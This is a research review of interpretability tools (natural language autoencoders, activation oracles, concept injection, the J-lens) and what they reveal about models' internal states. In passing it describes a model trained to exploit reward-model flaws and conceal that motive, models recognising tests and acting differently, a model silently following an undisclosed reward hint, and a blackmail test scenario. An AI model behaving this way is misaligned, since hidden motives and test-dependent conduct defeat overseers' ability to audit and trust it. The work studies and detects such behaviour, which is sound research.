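Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ(z)‖², the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the activation h and those in its reconstruction ĥ(z). The reconstructor learns this as an ordinary prediction task, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the lowest error more likely. If three descriptions had errors of 0.41, 0.30 and 0.22 (invented numbers), the verbalizer would become more likely to write descriptions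 like the third.

The researchers report the share of variation that the reconstruction recovers:

score = 1 − error / error from always guessing the average activation

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the reconstruction gave an error of 0.24, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6–0.8.

The score does not depend on whether the text is readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and guessed what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. This training alone gave a score of 0.3–0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to this starting point.

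### Editing a description

In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written any of the second line.

To test whether this plan affected the output, the researchers changed the description's "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the results and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

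h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number but told it in the system prompt that even numbers would be rewarded. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations at one token, odd answers increased more than with a random push. But the behaviour depended on small details of the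 set-up, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

These edits are better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a direction that affects the model. A researcher might get a similar direction without the verbalizer, from two handwritten descriptions, one of a rabbit rhyme and one of a mouse rhyme.

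In other cases, evidence from outside the method supported the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. In another case, Claude reported 491 as the answer to a sum after a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph showed the same.

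### A planted motive

The autoencoder also helped audit a model with a known hidden motive. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this. The model first read documents about an invented study, which described 52 supposed flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then learned to act on 47 of them. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour.

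According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time when it had the autoencoder but not the model's training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect strange behaviours to their shared motive, and did not significantly increase how many of them the agent found.

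The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights may already have encoded the secret, and it could have written about reward models without reading the idea from the activation. Its weights can't be the whole explanation, since autoencoders trained on a later layer of the same model did not mention reward models. An auditor who only wants to find the motive may not care where the idea came from. But if it came from the verbalizer's weights, the description would not show that the motive was active at that moment.

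### Unspoken test awareness

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if any description indicated awareness of being tested. They flagged 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, 16% of the responses in a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

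Flagging a response when any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test could produce many false alarms. An error in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of responses. The low rate of flags on real conversations suggests that errors are rarer than this, at least on ordinary text. The method also misses cases. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion, and even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

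No one can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they pushed the activations towards test awareness and fell when they pushed them away from it. Rewriting test questions to look more like real messages lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 tests.

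Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that these checks show only that some state distinguishes tests from real use. The measure would change in the same way if that state represented a question's artificial style or a familiar format. Some descriptions named SWE-bench itself, but a model can recognise a format without concluding that its actions have no real consequences, and that conclusion is what matters for safety.

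### Good reconstructions from false sentences

A description must carry information about the activation for the reconstruction to succeed, but it doesn't have to be true. Suppose a model has only two possible activations, one for Paris and one for Rome. If the verbalizer writes "Rome" for the first and "Paris" for the second, and the reconstructor learns the same swap, the reconstructions are perfect even though every description is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French. This lowered the score only slightly, but a swap like the one above would also survive translation.

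In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's normal guesses, and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting descriptions | Reconstruction score | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
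| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well, even though its descriptions contained hardly any true claims. One reason may be that even its false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each normal description, the part about the last word, still scored 0.67. Training did remove uninformative text. When Zhang and Turner had Claude end every description with a demand to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds.

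Anthropic's own autoencoders also invent details. The description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Zhang and Turner report that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but that false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. For example, a wrong name from the right Korean dynasty still indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history.

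An independent evaluation, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), found invented content in the descriptions from all four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The evaluation used a language model to check each claim against the original text and found between 76% and 93% of claims unsupported or contradicted. However, a second judge that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description contained "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", which are wrong but keep part of the real surname's spelling.

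The percentages may exaggerate the problem, because a statement about what the model plans to write could count as unsupported if it isn't in the text yet, but the trend is harder to dismiss. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude autoencoders. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction will make the descriptions more truthful.

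Lek and colleagues also changed what the reward measures. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two options, but the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose right over up, and the description earns a reward. For Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% with standard training to 61%, which is still a majority.

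Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that directly rewarding true statements throughout training made the descriptions vaguer. Adding the reward only for the last 50 rounds improved accuracy without making them much vaguer.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that a description can be wrong. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and treating the results as hypotheses to check by other methods. They also see two advantages over asking the model whether it recognised a test. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions from the whole conversation. And because its reward depends on encoding the activation, it might report honestly even if the target model would lie.

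Šekrst and Geld reply that the reward covers only the part of a description that identifies the activation. "This state responds to words like 'sorry'" may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. "The model is deciding to soften bad news" is a further claim about what the state does, and a false version with similar wording could score just as well. Independent checks are hardest to find for hidden motives and deception, where the tool would be most useful. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the claim, turning the edit into a push as in the couplet experiment, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

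### One layer at one position

Even a true description covers only what is present at one layer and one position, not how it got there or what later layers do with it. Bazzani and Mossing added a concept to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 and found that their standard autoencoder, which was trained on layer 24, named the concept more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. A version that read 28 layers at once was better at detecting such concepts. Adding a summary of earlier positions helped identify when a book was written but made little difference on the other tests.

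Longer training did not always help either. Descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematics problems became more useful early in training and then less useful, even though reconstruction kept improving. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation at one layer, and describing the solution method may add little to that.

In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a related tool that would describe what happens between two layers instead of what is present at one. This would come closer to explaining a process, but the work is at an early stage.

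Reading many positions takes a lot of computation because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer conversations and for monitoring a model throughout its training. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B autoencoder also took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours.

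### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues) introduced the method in December 2025. A blog post by jaisood, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, describes two predecessors from 2024. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a new prompt designed to produce an explanation, and LatentQA trains a second model to answer questions about activations.

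These methods differ mainly in what they use in place of a correct answer.

| Method | What the reader model receives | What replaces a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | An activation in a new prompt | Nothing, since the reader gets no special training |
| LatentQA | Activations and a question | Facts known from an instruction in the original text |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | Those facts, labels from classification tasks, and nearby words in the text |
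| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | The activation itself, which the description must help to rebuild |

For example, a researcher tells a model to talk about quantum mechanics, saves activations from later in the conversation, and asks the oracle how the assistant engages the user. The researcher knows the right answer from the instruction. Training used about a million examples and took only 10 H100 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B. But researchers can train the oracle only on questions whose answers they know, and must hope that it also answers questions about hidden motives correctly.

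Unlike an autoencoder, an oracle can answer a specific question, but the question may also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by 10%. When they asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. They think an unprompted description is stronger evidence, because nobody has told the verbalizer what to look for.

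### Guessing from context

A reader model can also answer correctly by working out the original text from the activation and then drawing its own conclusion, much as a powerful probe could replay an Othello game by itself. A correct answer therefore doesn't necessarily show that the target model drew the same conclusion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers as partial remedies for oracles' other faults, such as invented and vague answers.

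*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposes a test in which a separate model reconstructs the input text from the activation, and a language model answers the question from that text alone. If the language model does as well as the reader that received the activation, the benchmark doesn't show that the reader learned anything about the target model beyond its input. According to a later version of the paper, *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, verbalization methods could succeed on existing benchmarks without access to the target model's activations.

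Tests where the text doesn't give away the answer have produced weak results. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B had an AUROC of 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On arithmetic problems, it invented numbers. It did better than an ordinary language model at predicting words in a model's chain of thought, scoring 0.38 against 0.30 for the next word and 0.45 against 0.20 for the previous one, where 1 is perfect. So it gets some information from activations, but more about what the text contained than about what the model would do.

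Karvonen, who led the oracle paper, and colleagues later tested both methods on behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's response. Access to an oracle, an autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the response.

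Bazzani and Mossing found a more encouraging result. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore brought out information that Qwen had but did not report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen without any descriptions, so another model could often get this information from the text.

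Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions could show if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test improved in the first 100 rounds of training but not afterwards, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. If so, even a perfect description of an activation could mention the hint without showing whether it changed the answer.

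## Which internal states a model can report

Oracles and autoencoders read a model's activations from outside. Researchers can also ask the model itself what is in its activations, but they can judge its reply only if they already know the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic therefore added a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything, a method he calls concept injection.

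### Concept injection

To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activation just before the reply and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added the resulting list of numbers, v, to the residual stream during a different conversation:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. In this conversation's prompt, the model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

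A model could give the right answer for the wrong reason, so Lindsey set four criteria for a real report:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** The description depends on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to is accurate, but it would write the same thing whatever its activations were.
- **Internality.** The state influences the report inside the network. A model that has just written three sentences about bread could infer the injection by reading them.
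- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in this state. Injecting "love" might make a model write "I am thinking about love" only because it was about to produce that word anyway.

The yes-or-no question helps with the last two. The model has to answer it before writing anything about bread, and the word "yes" has no obvious connection to bread. Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

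Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and correctly naming about 20% of the injected concepts at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, the standard models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model also did not seem to say "yes" just to get a chance to mention the concept, since it still detected 18% of injections when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

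Even the successful reports included details that nobody could check. In one, the model said the injected thought stood out unnaturally, a detail Lindsey thinks may be an embellishment.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking for an explanation. He wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model more often said it had meant the word, and gave a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had planned to say "bread", but the reason it gave was made up.

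### Detecting an injection without identifying it

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injections. They found that features they call gates promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Other features, called evidence carriers, become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each making a small contribution. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on the same gates.

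To test this, the researchers injected concepts while holding the main gates at their normal activity, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They tested naming the concept separately by starting the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Holding the gates the same way reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detecting an injection and identifying it seem to be largely separate processes.

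*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from the wrong answers of two larger open models. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but correctly named only 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, but they were mostly common, concrete words. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which someone notices that something has happened and then makes up what it was.

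Their controls also show that injection can easily produce false claims. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injection more often than it made either of these false claims, so some of the effect remains after allowing for them, but it is much smaller than the raw detection rate.

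Training strongly affects whether a model reports an injection at all. Macar and colleagues tested the open model OLMo at successive stages of training and found that it could distinguish injections from controls only after a stage that used pairs of better and worse replies. In Gemma, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about the injection.

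### Whether injection only weakens a "no"

*Introspection or entropy?* (Sridharan, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for much of this. On this view, injection makes the model less certain of whatever it was going to answer. Since the model normally answers "no" to "Did you detect an injected thought?", being less certain makes it answer "yes" more often.

Lindsey's control questions might not reveal such an effect, because the model is so sure of their answers. Suppose injection raises the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" by 4 on every question (the numbers are invented). A rise from −2 to 2 increases the probability of "yes" from 12% to 88%, but a rise from −10 to −6 increases it only from 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers.

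Sridharan therefore compared the scores directly in 14 open models. On average, injection shifted the detection question towards "yes" no more than it shifted questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". The difference between the two shifts varied widely, however, from +4.1 in one small Qwen model to −2.8 in a larger one. Injection also tended to push questions such as "Is the Earth round?" towards "no", as the explanation predicts, though not in every model.

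In another test, Sridharan asked about one concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. A model that could identify the concept should say "yes" to "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" more often when the injection was about oceans than when it was about masquerades. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. When a model names the right concept, Sridharan attributes this to "concept leakage", in which the injection continues while the model writes and makes the injected word more likely.

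This test is strong evidence against access to the specific concept, but it doesn't rule out the general detection that Lederman and Mahowald propose, which would respond the same way whether the injected concept was oceans or masquerades. They also found that stopping the injection before the reply sharply reduced correct naming but affected detection much less, so leakage explains much of the naming in Qwen.

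It can't explain all of it. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and others in which the injection covered only the first turn of a conversation, so the model could detect it later only through stored activations. The model detected the injection 0.3% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 39.9% of the time when the prompt explained how such introspection might work. In a comment on *Introspection or entropy?*, researchers from that project report that the model could also identify concepts after the injection had stopped.

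The gates and the loss of certainty may also be partly the same thing, because many gates respond to text around negative answers in general, and suppressing them could weaken a "no" on other questions too. It is unclear how much of the detection is specific to injected thoughts. Sridharan also did not test the Claude models that did best in the original study.

### The Jacobian lens

A model that can detect an artificially injected concept may still be unable to report the states it uses in ordinary work. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which examines those ordinary states. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

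The study's main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model writes at that point or later. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives how fast one number in the final residual stream changes as one number in an earlier activation increases. The researchers average these tables for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

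The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t and every position t′ at or after it. To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's last table of weights, U:

scores = U × rescale(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The readout is the tokens with the highest scores. Without J_ℓ, this method would be the logit lens, which works less well in earlier layers because activations there have a different format.

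Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect in one text. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in nearly all of 1,000 prompts, so its average effect is about 2. A push in another direction might raise the score by 6 in one riddle and have no effect in the other 999 prompts, for an average of 0.006.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Without this limit, the vectors might reproduce any activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. With it, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Its contents were mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers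 they mainly showed the next word.

### Swapping what the model reports

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was high in the readout, and Claude answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "soccer" and "rugby" J-lens vectors in the activation and left everything else unchanged. To use invented numbers, 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby" would become 1 and 5. Claude now answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the J-space only recorded a decision made elsewhere, as a scoreboard records the score of a game, changing it would not have changed the answer.

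But the lens picks out directions because they affect words, so we would expect swapping them to change what the model says. The swap with J-lens vectors alone is therefore a weak test of the claim about reports. The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* makes a related objection, that focusing on "verbalizable representations" makes the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness.

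In a second version of the test, the researchers computed each concept's pattern by Lindsey's method, without the lens, and split it into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each for a swap.

| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
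| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept's pattern | 59% |
| The rest of the pattern | 5% |

Because of the scaling, the test compares the directions of the two parts, not how much each contributes at its natural size. The 5% is the most informative figure because the rest of the pattern holds most of what distinguishes one concept from another, yet it hardly affected the report. Even that small effect disappeared when the researchers also held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, so it must have passed through the J-space.

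The study also links the J-space to reports of injected concepts. Certain attention heads are unusually good at copying J-lens vectors from one text position to another. Disabling the top 1% of these heads reduced reports of an injected concept from 54% to 9%, but changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

### Information the model uses but does not report

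A model can use information that never enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", which is an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When asked for the next word's part of speech, Claude answered "adjective", and adjective-related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. They found a similar result for the past tense.

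The part of speech guided Claude's choice in both cases, but its name entered the J-space only when the question asked for it. The lens can detect only words, so this result alone can't show that the label was irrelevant to the first answer. Two further experiments combined the readings with swaps. In one, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude worked on a Spanish passage, and in the other, they replaced line lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties.

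| Task | Is the label in the J-space? | Does the swap change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a Spanish passage | Yes | No, it stays in Spanish |
| Name the language, or an author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes, to "French" or Victor Hugo |
| Continue a text with line breaks at the usual width | No | No |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes, from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes, from F to S |

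The Spanish experiment covered only eight passages and the line-length experiment only eleven, but the pattern was consistent. *J-Space*, an independent explainer on Hugging Face, interprets the Spanish result as evidence that the model uses the same fact through two routes, one for continuing the text and one for reports and flexible reasoning.

If so, a true explanation can still fail to describe how the model produced its answer. Suppose someone asks Claude why it wrote "unacceptable", and it replies that the sentence needed an adjective. This is correct, but Claude could have worked out that the word was an adjective when it was asked, without any access to how it had chosen the word.

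### Silent intermediate steps

The J-space is more useful for explaining how a model combines facts without writing out the intermediate step. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

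This could also happen if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8". The researchers therefore compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier than the answer swaps, by a margin of about 17% of the network's depth, which is consistent with the model finding the animal before its number of legs.

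Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a similar alternative in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited him to write. "The country that makes champagne" might activate a general direction for Frenchness, which the model could add to a direction for capitals to get Paris without first representing France. He thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely for Claude. He and his colleagues replicated the study's core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, though, swapping the answer in Qwen worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so those prompts may not involve two separate steps.

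The researchers again checked the result with patterns found without the lens. Swapping the J-space part of an intermediate concept's pattern changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest of the pattern, which is the larger part, did so in 28%, but in only 6% when the J-space values were held fixed. So the rest did matter here, but mostly because later layers used it to write the concept into the J-space.

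The readout can show several steps in sequence. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 appeared at successively later layers. But small numbers did less well in tests that swapped one concept for another across sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between number words worked worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that differs from their tokens.

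### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space is needed for by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was likely to say next, so that the deletion would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. With the strongest deletion, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and open trivia questions fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the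 written steps partly replaced the J-space.

The researchers describe the tasks that survive as automatic and the others as flexible. They can't yet predict which tasks will belong to which group. They suggest one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks survive would be true by definition. The trivia result also shows that the boundary isn't obvious, since recalling a single fact sounds automatic.

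### The workspace hypothesis

The study takes its main idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel, and a small amount of information at a time enters a workspace they all share. People can report and reason with the information in the workspace, but they have no such access to most of the brain's other processing. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's best-known neural version, examine how well the J-space fits it.

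Dehaene and Naccache find the J-space's resemblance to the brain's workspace striking, especially because nobody designed the J-space. The same J-space contents serve many tasks, and MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences. The brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer has no such loops within a single pass. About 25 J-lens vectors can be active at once, compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind, though many of the 25 are closely related words. When the words in a list were unrelated, the J-space held only about six at a time across all layers.

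In the brain, information also tends to enter the workspace completely or not at all. The commentators asked for a test of this, and in the final study Gurnee and colleagues fed Claude mixtures of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network they settled on one country or the other.

In another test, from experiments on self-control, Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Deleting "France" from the early J-space layers didn't stop Claude from naming France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name another country. The same content can therefore be necessary for avoiding a word even when it isn't necessary for saying it.

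### Reporting a result and reporting a process

The J-lens readout for the arithmetic problem shows 21 but not how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. Neel Nanda says more generally that the lens finds variables rather than the algorithms that compute them. If a model's reports draw mainly on the J-space, it may be able to report intermediate results but not the processes that produced them. This would fit Claude's account of 36 + 59, which gave the right sum but the wrong method. Dehaene and Naccache cite that case as a sign of such a gap, but note that the evidence is still thin. They add that people, too, can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking.

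The line-length experiment is the study's best support for this idea. Claude tracked the length to break lines, but no number appeared in the J-space until a question required one. The invented reasons for "bread" are also consistent with the idea, since the model had some access to an earlier intention but not to its cause.

What a model can report may, however, depend more on whether something has a ready name that many parts of the network use than on whether it is a result or part of a process. A rough estimate near 92, or a neuron that multiplies positions on two circles, has no such name. In one experiment, Claude had to repeat or switch an earlier choice depending on whether the outcome had made it happy or sad. The J-space contained words for the right strategy, and swapping them reversed the choice. A strategy is part of a process, but this one had a simple name that was already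 in the prompt. GPT-4o's partly accurate reports of its decision weights also count against a strict division between results and processes, unless it had merely learned matching descriptions.

The lens has the same bias, which makes this hard to test. It can name only concepts that are single tokens, so it shows a prompt injection as "prompt" and "injection". It also lists concepts without the relations between them, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which depends on which. Some readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model's real workspace has more structure than the lens shows, and they don't know what determines which information enters it. The workspace might contain descriptions of a process in a form that the lens can't read.

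The two-step experiments also measured how a swap changed the answer, but not whether Claude could afterwards report the step it had used. A model that says it thought of a spider may be remembering the step or working it out again from the question. To find out which, researchers could swap "spider" for "ant" only while the model answers "6", then ask which animal it had in mind. They would have to keep the model from inferring the animal from the 6, perhaps by hiding its answer. If the model then said "ant", that would show its report depended on the state it had used, while "spider" would suggest that it had solved the riddle again.
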